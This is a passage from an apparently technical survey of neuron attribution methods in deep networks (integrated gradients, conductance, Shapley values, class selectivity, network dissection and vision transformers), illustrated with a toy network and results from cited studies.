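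For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests replacing each word's vector with zeros. No real word has an all-zero vector, but the paper argues that unimportant words tend to have short vectors. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, see no obvious baseline for text. They applied neuron integrated gradients to three models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and replaced the tokens under study with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. They did not test how much the rankings depend on this choice.

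### The choice of path

Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for a straight line on grounds of symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two input features with the same values and interchangeable roles.

This argument does not apply to hidden neurons, because a straight line through the inputs usually becomes a curve through the activations. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ both end at 4, but $h_1$ reaches 4 in the first half of the path and $h_2$ stays at zero until the second half. $h_1$ has already brought the sum to the cap when $h_2$ starts to rise. Their conductances are then 4 and 0, although the output depends on both neurons in the same way and their final activations are equal.

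An activation can also rise and then fall, as Lundstrom and colleagues note. A neuron could be at zero on both the black image and the photograph but active somewhere in between. If its activation rises while the output responds to it and falls after the output has levelled off, the neuron gets a positive conductance. Yet setting it to zero on the photograph would change nothing, because it is already at zero there.

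Much of the path can lie outside the range of normal inputs. When Sundararajan and colleagues brightened photographs from black in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, GoogLeNet's score for the winning class levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness for most of them. Much of the conductance may therefore come from images far darker than the one whose label we want to explain. Lundstrom and colleagues describe alternative paths for attributing predictions to input features, including one that gradually removes blur from the image. Vast and colleagues kept the straight path but concentrated the steps where the model's decision changes, which improves the numerical estimate without making the intermediate inputs more realistic.

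They also say they cannot explain what negative scores mean for a neuron's role. The formula allows at least two explanations. The neuron may lower the output when it is active, as $h_4$ does, or it may raise the output but be less active on the input than on the baseline.

### Variants and noise in language models

Many recent papers on language models use the name "integrated gradients" for scores that differ from conductance. Arora and colleagues distinguish two common variants. The first still moves the input along the path but multiplies the neuron's average gradient by its total change in activation. In the small network, this equals conductance because every activation grows at a constant rate. When activations grow unevenly, the scores may not add up to the change in the output.

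The second variant changes the activations directly and leaves the input alone. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) gives a formula of this type, which scales one MLP neuron's activation up from zero. If the other neurons in its layer keep their usual activations, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\int_0^1 h_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{\alpha h_j} d\alpha = F(h_j) - F(0)$$

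The right-hand side is the effect of zero ablation, so the score matches that of removing a single neuron but takes longer to compute. It has the same weakness with redundancy, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both score zero. Scaling all the activations in the layer together would restore completeness and give 2.4 and 1.6 again.

Numerical noise affects all the versions that integrate. Gradients in deep networks can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points on the path, so a sum over a few steps may be inaccurate. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLUs, the integrated gradients of the inputs may change arbitrarily fast as the image changes, so two nearly identical images could get noticeably different explanations. Averaging over several slightly noisy copies of the input reduces the problem but multiplies the computation.

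Arora and colleagues found a score that needs less computation and worked better for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It is computed in a single backward pass that treats the model's nonlinearities as fixed multipliers, and about 200 neurons chosen this way nearly reproduced the model's behaviour on the task. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes and generally more neurons for the same result. However, they used the variant of integrated gradients that changes the activations, so the comparison does not show how conductance would have performed.

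Vast and colleagues found some independent support for neuron integrated gradients, though for attention heads rather than MLP neurons. In the smallest of their three models, earlier intervention studies had already identified eight of the ten highest-scoring heads as matching words between the query and the passage. In the two larger models, the method also gave high scores to attention directed at a separator token. The MLP neurons at that token were unimportant, so Vast and colleagues suspected that the token mainly absorbs attention and carries no information about relevance.

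## Shared credit: the Shapley value of a neuron

Removing one neuron at a time gives misleading scores when neurons interact. Redundant neurons, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the four-neuron network, get no credit, while neurons that affect the output only together get too much. For example, if the output is $\min(h_1, h_2)$ and the activations are 1 and 3, each neuron scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

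In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among players who depend on one another. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies it to trained networks. The players are the neurons, and the payoff $V(S)$ is the quantity of interest when only the neurons in the set $S$ are intact.

### Averaging over every order

Suppose we remove all the neurons, then restore them one at a time and credit each with the change in $V$ when it returns. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

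$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order and $S_\pi$ is the set of neurons that come before neuron $i$ in it. Many orders put the same neurons ahead of $i$. Grouping these orders gives the usual formula for $n$ neurons:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in $S$ come before $i$.

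In the four-neuron network, with zero as the replacement value, 12 of the 24 orders restore $h_1$ before $h_2$. In those orders $h_1$ raises the capped sum from 0 to 4 and $h_2$ adds nothing. In the other 12 their roles are reversed, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each contribute 2 on average. Neuron $h_3$ always adds 1 and $h_4$ always subtracts 1.

| Neuron | Effect of single removal | Shapley value | Conductance |
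|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Shapley values satisfy completeness because the changes in $V$ within any one order add up to the difference in $V$ between the intact network and the network with every neuron removed. If $V$ is accuracy, that difference is smaller than the intact network's accuracy, since a network without working neurons is still correct some of the time.

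Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three axioms. A neuron that never changes $V$, whichever other neurons are present, must get a value of zero. Two neurons that would always have the same effect on $V$ must get equal values. If $V$ is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value must be the sum of its values for each. Because of this last property, hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute the neurons' values on their own patients and then add the results.

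Only the Shapley value satisfies these three axioms and completeness, which Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) list as a separate axiom in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. The Banzhaf value, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as an alternative, gives every set $S$ equal weight and satisfies the three axioms but not completeness. Suppose three neurons feed a sum capped at 4 and each can reach the cap alone. Their Shapley values are 4/3 each, which add up to 4, but their Banzhaf values are 1 each, which add up to only 3.

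### Why conductance divides the total differently

The Shapley value considers only neurons that are fully present or fully absent. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each reach the cap alone, they are interchangeable and must get equal shares. If $h_1$ had an activation of 100, its share would still be 2. Conductance instead raises all the activations together, so $h_1$ grows by 6 for every 4 that $h_2$ grows until the sum reaches the cap. When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, this method gives scores proportional to the inputs, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call proportionality in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

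Splitting the neurons into smaller pieces turns their Shapley values into the values that conductance gives. If two identical neurons replace $h_1$ and each adds 3 to the sum, the output stays the same, but their combined Shapley value is 2.33 and that of $h_2$ falls to 1.67. If we instead split both original neurons into pieces that each add 1 to the sum, the ten identical pieces share a total of 4, so each gets 0.4. The six pieces of $h_1$ then get 2.4 and the four pieces of $h_2$ get 1.6, the same values as with conductance.

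*OperatorSHAP* (2026) sets out the general result, which is that the Shapley values of ever finer players converge to a limit called the Aumann–Shapley value. This limit is what integrated gradients computes. (Proportionality alone does not prove that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method, and Lundstrom and colleagues dispute published proofs of its uniqueness.)

For $h_3$ and $h_4$ the two methods agree because both neurons affect the output linearly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) shows that single removals, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values in a linear model with a zero baseline.

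Neither way of dividing the credit is wrong. The two methods also disagree when the output is $\min(h_1, h_2)$, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The Shapley value seems more natural for pruning and repair, which remove whole neurons.

### Estimating the values in a large network

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $V$ for every subset of neurons. Even for the 32 layers of a language model, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number of evaluations at $32 \times 2^{32}$, or about 137 billion. Ghorbani and Zou therefore had to estimate the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, without retraining the network.

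The algorithm removes filters one by one from the intact network in a random order. After each removal, it measures $V$ on a random batch of 128 images and credits the removed filter with the drop. Averaging these drops over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of each filter's Shapley value.

To save time, the algorithm stops removing filters once performance falls below a threshold and gives all the remaining filters zero credit for that ordering. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it, so this step, called truncation, skips more than 90% of the evaluations.

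The algorithm can use even fewer samples because it only has to find the top $k$ filters (here 100), not measure every value precisely. It uses a multi-armed bandit method, which keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. It continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value, and stops when none are left. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

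The Inception-v3 run took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines, so Ghorbani and Zou say the two methods need similar amounts of computation. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. With their settings of 100 images and 50 steps, the faster formula from the previous section would need only about 5,000 forward and backward passes to score all the filters.

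### Removing the highest-scoring filters

When $V$ was overall accuracy, a few filters had large Shapley values and most had values close to zero. Removing the 10 filters with the largest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. Ghorbani and Zou measured these effects on 25,000 images that they had not used to compute the values.

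The random control matches the number of filters but not their position. High-scoring filters were more common in the early layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Drawing the random filters from the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from position.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one class, using the network's recall on that class as $V$. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest. For each of the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise that class but left overall accuracy intact. One zebra filter responded to diagonal stripes, and one dumbbell filter responded to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

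Because of the exclusion, these filters are the most specific to a class, but not necessarily the ones the network most needs to recognize it. A texture filter that the network needs for zebras and for hundreds of other classes would never appear on the list. The exclusion also helps explain why overall accuracy held up.

On this test the Shapley value found more damaging filters than weight size, activation size or single removals did. For carousels, Ghorbani and Zou also compared it with conductance:

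| Filters chosen by | Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 | Without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20% | 8% |
| Conductance | 64% | 40% |

The test used only 25 carousel images, so 8% means two correct answers. Across all classes, removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing filters ranked by conductance took about twice as many. Both comparisons favour the Shapley value, but Ghorbani and Zou estimated it using the same kind of removal that they then used to test it.

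### Repair by removing harmful neurons

A negative Shapley value means that a neuron lowers performance on average, so removing it may repair a fault without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet with 2,976 filters that classified faces by gender. It was 98.0% accurate on photographs of celebrities but much less accurate on Black women. They used accuracy on PPB, a set of faces balanced by gender and race, as $V$, and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the held-out half of PPB, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on Black women's faces and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average. Accuracy on the celebrities fell only slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance instead raised the average to 88.7%.

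If the four groups are equally large, as Ghorbani and Zou describe them, the 27.2-point gain for Black women accounts for the entire 6.8-point rise in average accuracy. White women's accuracy also rose substantially, so men's accuracy must have fallen. One possible explanation is that the repair partly shifted the classifier towards answering "female".

Another repair removed 16 filters from Inception-v3 to defend against adversarial examples. This cut an attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. The success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by 37% on average. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack that works.

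The sum of several neurons' Shapley values does not predict the effect of removing them together. In the four-neuron network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ have values of 2 and 1, but removing both lowers $m$ by only 1. *NeuFair* (2024) therefore searches directly for a group of neurons whose joint removal improves fairness with little loss of performance.

Newer work also adjusts harmful neurons instead of deleting them. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) locates suspicious neurons with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass, and then searches for better weights. On two datasets about income and credit, the method reduced a measure of unfairness by 78.05% on average, while accuracy fell by 1.84%. The method also removes backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer.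 To locate a backdoor, it compares the network with a clean copy, which the owner of a compromised network may not have.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine how to divide $V$ but leave its definition open, including the choice of value that replaces a removed neuron. If we fix removed neurons at their means over the two inputs used earlier, (3.5, 3, 10, 1), $m$ on the first input is 4 even with every neuron removed. All four Shapley values are then 0 instead of 2, 2, 1 and −1, and both sets of values satisfy every axiom.

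Sundararajan and Najmi make this objection about input features. They list several ways to define a feature's absence, which can produce very different Shapley values, and conclude that the uniqueness result gives no reason to trust any one of them. In a linear model of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, but one common definition of absence still gave them credit because they were correlated with the other three.

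Shapley values also depend on the choice of players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that counting a redundant copy of a feature as a separate player can change the scores of all the features, even though the predictions stay the same. Replacing $h_1$ with two smaller neurons had a similar effect above. The ranking can therefore depend on whether training happens to use one neuron or two for the same function.

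### Credit from damaged networks

Most of the sets $S$ in the formula describe networks that never occur in normal use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that unfamiliar combinations of inputs could distort Shapley values, and Kumar and colleagues make a similar criticism. The problem may be worse for neurons, because most subsets leave a network that does not work at all.

This weakens the Shapley value's main advantage over single removals, its handling of redundancy. Suppose a network works normally until it has lost a random 10% of its filters, and then fails completely. A filter without a backup gets credit whenever it is among the first 10% removed, which happens in 10% of orders. A filter with one backup gets credit only if both are among the first 10% and the backup is removed first, which happens in 0.5% of orders, so it gets a twentieth of the credit for a job of the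 same size. This problem does not arise in the four-neuron network, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ still matter after all the other neurons have been removed.

Real networks fail more gradually, but Ghorbani and Zou's dropout experiment is consistent with this argument. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which tends to encourage redundancy, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. Removing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

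Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, note that individual Shapley values cannot show whether two neurons are redundant, and suggest measuring pairs. In digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one. They attribute the difference to the unpenalised networks spreading the work over more neurons. In unpenalised networks with up to 50 neurons, the values barely correlated with weight size.

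### Use in language models

Without truncation, a single random order takes one evaluation per neuron, which is impractical for language models with millions of MLP neurons. Researchers have mostly used fewer, larger components as the players instead. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the credit within an attention head among its query, key and value inputs, so an exact calculation needs only eight combinations.

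Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer has eight experts, which are alternative MLPs, and the model uses two of them for each token. With 1,000 random orders, the calculation took just under nine days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 65% to zero. Removing the 70 that contributed least reduced it by only 14%. Each expert contains thousands of neurons, so the results do not show which neurons matter. *SHAPE* (2026) adapts the score for pruning by focusing on groups of experts that the model selects together. This should make the score depend less on unrealistic combinations.

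In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) computed Shapley values for individual coordinates of attention-head outputs in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. To limit computation, D'Souza scored whole heads first and then only the coordinates within the top 10% of heads. The payoff $V$ was the accuracy of a probe, a separate classifier trained on the model's activations to distinguish stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Removing about 5% of the coordinates, in order of Shapley value, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

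The language models themselves hardly changed when D'Souza removed the high-scoring coordinates. The share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama and from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2, where 50% would mean no preference. D'Souza suggests that the models carry the same information in many other places. The coordinates had scored highly because they helped the probe, but the models still preferred stereotyped sentences without them.

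## Selectivity: whether neurons that respond to a class decide it

D'Souza's high-scoring coordinates carried information about stereotypes, but the language models hardly relied on it. Similarly, some neurons in image classifiers are far more active on photographs of one class than on any others, but the network may not use them to recognise that class.

### Responding to a class and causing the classification

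Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with an index adapted from neuroscience. They computed a neuron's mean activation on the test images of each class, first averaging over positions if the neuron was a filter. The index compares the highest class mean, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

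A neuron with a mean activation of 8 on its preferred class and 2 on the rest has an index of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it is active for only one class. Multiplying all the neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the index, which avoids the rescaling problem described earlier. The 0 to 1 range requires activations that are never negative, as with ReLUs.

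Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low index. A high index can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 8 on each of 100 dog breeds and 0 on the other 900 ImageNet classes. Its mean over the 999 non-preferred classes is only 0.79, so its index is 0.82, even though its average response is the same for all 100 breeds.

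The formula also leaves out how later layers use the neuron's activation. Suppose the neuron with an index of 0.6 prefers cats, and the network adds half of its activation to every class's logit. The neuron responds to cats but has no effect on the decision, because only differences between logits matter. An edge detector might have the same mean activation on every class, and therefore an index of 0, but removing it could still ruin the classification if later layers depend on those edges.

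A "sentiment neuron" in a text model may respond to sentiment without driving the network's decisions about it. Its activation tracks whether a text is positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a later study in which removing it had minimal impact on the network's ability to label sentiment. Redundancy could also explain this result, since other neurons may compensate for the one removed.

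### Removing selective neurons

If selective neurons drive decisions, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues tested this by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring the effect on the test loss. In a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

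Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth may have contributed to the correlation, because selectivity increased with depth while removing neurons did the most damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, a measure that also counts information a neuron carries about several classes. They suggested that highly selective neurons may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading.

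Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. They studied an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a filter in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

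Averaged over all 365 classes, the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms contribute only (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall 0.2-point drop.

The two sets of results are compatible. In a network with 100 classes, removing a selective neuron might lower accuracy on one class by 20 points and leave the others unchanged, while removing an unselective neuron might lower accuracy on every class by 1 point. The selective neuron then looks less important by overall accuracy, which drops by 0.2 points rather than 1, but much more important by the largest drop in any one class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, where removing more selective filters caused smaller drops in overall accuracy but larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class.

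Judging a filter by its worst-affected class exaggerates its importance somewhat, because one of 365 classes will always have a few more images misclassified by chance. But for more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowers some class's accuracy by over 10 points, or more than 20 of its 200 test images. Chance is unlikely to explain drops of that size.

I doubt that averaging explains everything Morcos and colleagues found, though. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so losing 20 points on one class would still lower overall accuracy by 2 points. Redundancy may be part of the explanation. According to Leavitt and Morcos, another group confirmed the result for single removals, but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed several neurons together.

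Selectivity is also an imperfect guide to which class a filter supports. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a filter's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On filters from two AlexNets that it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Adding two other measures, including how well a filter matched visual concepts, raised its accuracy only to 39%.

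Zhou and colleagues removed filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters this way lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the same images to choose the filters and to measure the drop in accuracy, which would inflate these figures somewhat.

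How much a class depends on single filters also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout that switched off half the filters of the last convolutional layer at each step. Individual classes then depended much less on any single filter in that layer, but more on the filters in the layer before it.

### Changing selectivity during training

Removal tests a network that learned its other weights with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

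$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\bar{S}$$

$\bar{S}$ is the mean selectivity index, averaged over the filters in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

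| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from $\alpha = 0$ |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points, and the network could lose two thirds of its selectivity without doing worse than one trained without the penalty. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength they tried. At $\alpha = 5$, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

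The penalty could shift selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty generally reduced their selectivity too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum stayed about the same, so class information remained easy to extract just before the output, even if individual filters carried less of it.

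These experiments are strong evidence that a good classifier doesn't need highly selective neurons. They are weaker evidence about which neurons an ordinary classifier uses, because training with the penalty produces a different network. An AlexNet trained with such a penalty might learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed detector, but the one Zhou and colleagues studied depended on its bed detector.

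If networks can do without so much selectivity, why do they learn it? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. During the first epoch, selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

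Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three groups, with $\alpha = -20$. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was significantly lower throughout. When it began after the first epoch or later, the networks did almost as well as without it. The selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network may therefore be left over from a brief phase in which they were useful. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network is nearly linear in this phase, so later layers can use crude class information directly from earlier ones.

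Their removal experiments also help reconcile the earlier findings. After training, they removed each group's filters cumulatively, starting with the most selective. In the first three groups this did less damage than removing filters in random order, but in the last group it did more. The bed and waterfall detectors were also in a late layer, while the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came mainly from early ones. Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in later layers, but they removed only one filter at a time, which would miss the importance of filters that can compensate for each other's loss.

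### Matching neurons to concepts

The bed detector supports both bedrooms and youth hostels, so it may be better to describe it by the object it detects than by a class. Bau and colleagues do this systematically with a method called network dissection. For each filter, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the images. They mark the regions of each image where the filter is above that level, and compare them with the output of a separate model that labels objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The score for a filter and a concept is their intersection over union:

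$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{P(\text{filter active and concept present})}{P(\text{filter active or concept present})}$$

The probabilities are fractions of all positions in all images. For example, if snow covers 3% of positions, the filter is active at 1%, and the two overlap at 0.8%, the score is 0.8/(1 + 3 − 0.8) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues score each filter against 1,825 concepts and label it with the best match, ignoring scores below 0.04.

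The score depends on how common the concept is. A filter counts as active at only 1% of positions, so its score for a concept that covers 20% of positions cannot exceed 0.05, even if the filter responds to nothing else. The score also depends on the labelling model, which makes many mistakes.

Bau and colleagues applied the method to the scene classifier described earlier, a VGG-16 trained on Places. The filters in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One filter detected aeroplanes with a score of 0.09, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". A threshold on this filter's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

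Bau and colleagues used the ski resort experiment described earlier to test whether the network relies on these filters. They ranked the filters on training images and measured the effects of removal on new ones. The top four filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table adds the result of removing all but the top 20:

| Filters removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
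|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four neurons lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. These percentages understate the damage because guessing gives 50%. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% accuracy means the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%.

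Within this layer, the 20 filters are necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The result is typical of the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Ghorbani and Zou found similarly class-specific filters with the Shapley value.

Bau and colleagues found that the filters among the four most important for many classes were the easiest to interpret, in that they matched concepts best. Filters important to one class or none matched concepts less well. A snow detector, for instance, can help with any snowy scene. Ranking filters by class selectivity would tend to undervalue such a detector, because it responds to several classes.

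Adversarial examples provide evidence that does not depend on removing filters. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network labelled it "bedroom". This weakened the activations of detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of detectors for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the filters whose peak activations changed most were those that the removal tests had found important for the original or new class.

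### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, but many current image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens, along with an extra classification token whose final vector often determines the class scores. Recent studies of these models have again found small sets of neurons that matter much more to a decision than random ones. But they have not found a class that depends on as few neurons as in Bau and colleagues' network, and the neurons affect the decision by a different route.

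*Pruning by Block Benefit* (2025) measured how much each part of DeiT-S, a vision transformer, helped to separate the classes. The attention parts contributed steadily to the classification token, whereas the MLPs contributed almost nothing to it directly and mainly made the image patch tokens more informative. An MLP neuron may therefore affect the decision only after attention has moved information from the patch tokens to the classification token, and a study that measured neurons only at the classification token could miss this effect.

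Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons, one per layer, that together contribute most to the correct class. To score a set of neurons, they raised the neurons' activations together from zero and accumulated the gradients, much as in integrated gradients. In the 12-layer ViT-B-16, removing the chosen neurons for each image reduced accuracy by 2.4%. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead left accuracy almost unchanged, so a strong response was again a poor sign of importance.

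The same neurons tended to recur across images of one class, and similar classes tended to share them. But the effect of removing the chosen neurons depended heavily on training. In MAE-B-16, which has almost the same structure but first learned by reconstructing unlabeled images, removing them reduced accuracy by 26.5%.

In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the sets of connected neurons that its method found in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random ones lowered it by 0.81. The pattern may extend beyond images. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in a model that classifies music, removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected individual genres more than removing random neurons did. Removing those 26 neurons also improved the recognition of country and pop, so a neuron that supports one class may cause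 mistakes on another.

Two studies examined whether the important neurons in vision transformers are selective. *ReMem* (2025) found that the ten most influential neurons in an upper MLP layer were highly predictive of the class. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured selectivity in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last MLP that scored highest on attribution patching, with mean activations as replacement values. The activation of such a neuron can tell a random image of the class from a random image of another class about 85% of the time, where chance is 50%.

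However, these neurons are not dedicated to one class. Zhang found that each neuron's peak activations were spread, on average, as widely as if it responded equally to about 25 of the 1,000 classes. The selection also favours neurons that separate the class well, because their activations on the class's images are far from their means. The separation is easily disturbed, since further training on the same task lowered the 85% figure to 77%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.6%.

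One can also train a model to group its selective neurons together. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) gave each neuron of a pretrained model a position on a two-dimensional sheet, then fine-tuned the model so that neighbouring neurons responded alike. Clusters formed for faces, scenes and other categories. Suppressing a cluster impaired the model's perception of the matching category, and driving it biased that perception. The 339 neurons in the face cluster were only mildly selective, preferring faces by about a third of a standard deviation. Weakly selective neurons can evidently have a strong effect together, at least in a model trained to form clusters.

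Zhang's other experiments suggest that a decision about one class involves a large part of the network. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of components that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class when all other components were fixed at their means. The components included MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and coordinates of the vectors passed between layers. The sets averaged about 11,000 components, or 15% of the model's 74,160. Bau and colleagues needed only 4% of the filters in one layer, but they left all earlier layers intact, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

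About 2.7% of the components also appeared in at least 90% of the sets, 14 times what chance would produce. The sets were still partly specific to their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights with Wanda, without retraining, and accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator set brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own set reversed 93% of the drop in the class's log-probability, compared with at most 42% for the same number of weights from other classes' sets or from random components.

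## Attribution between paired prompts in language models

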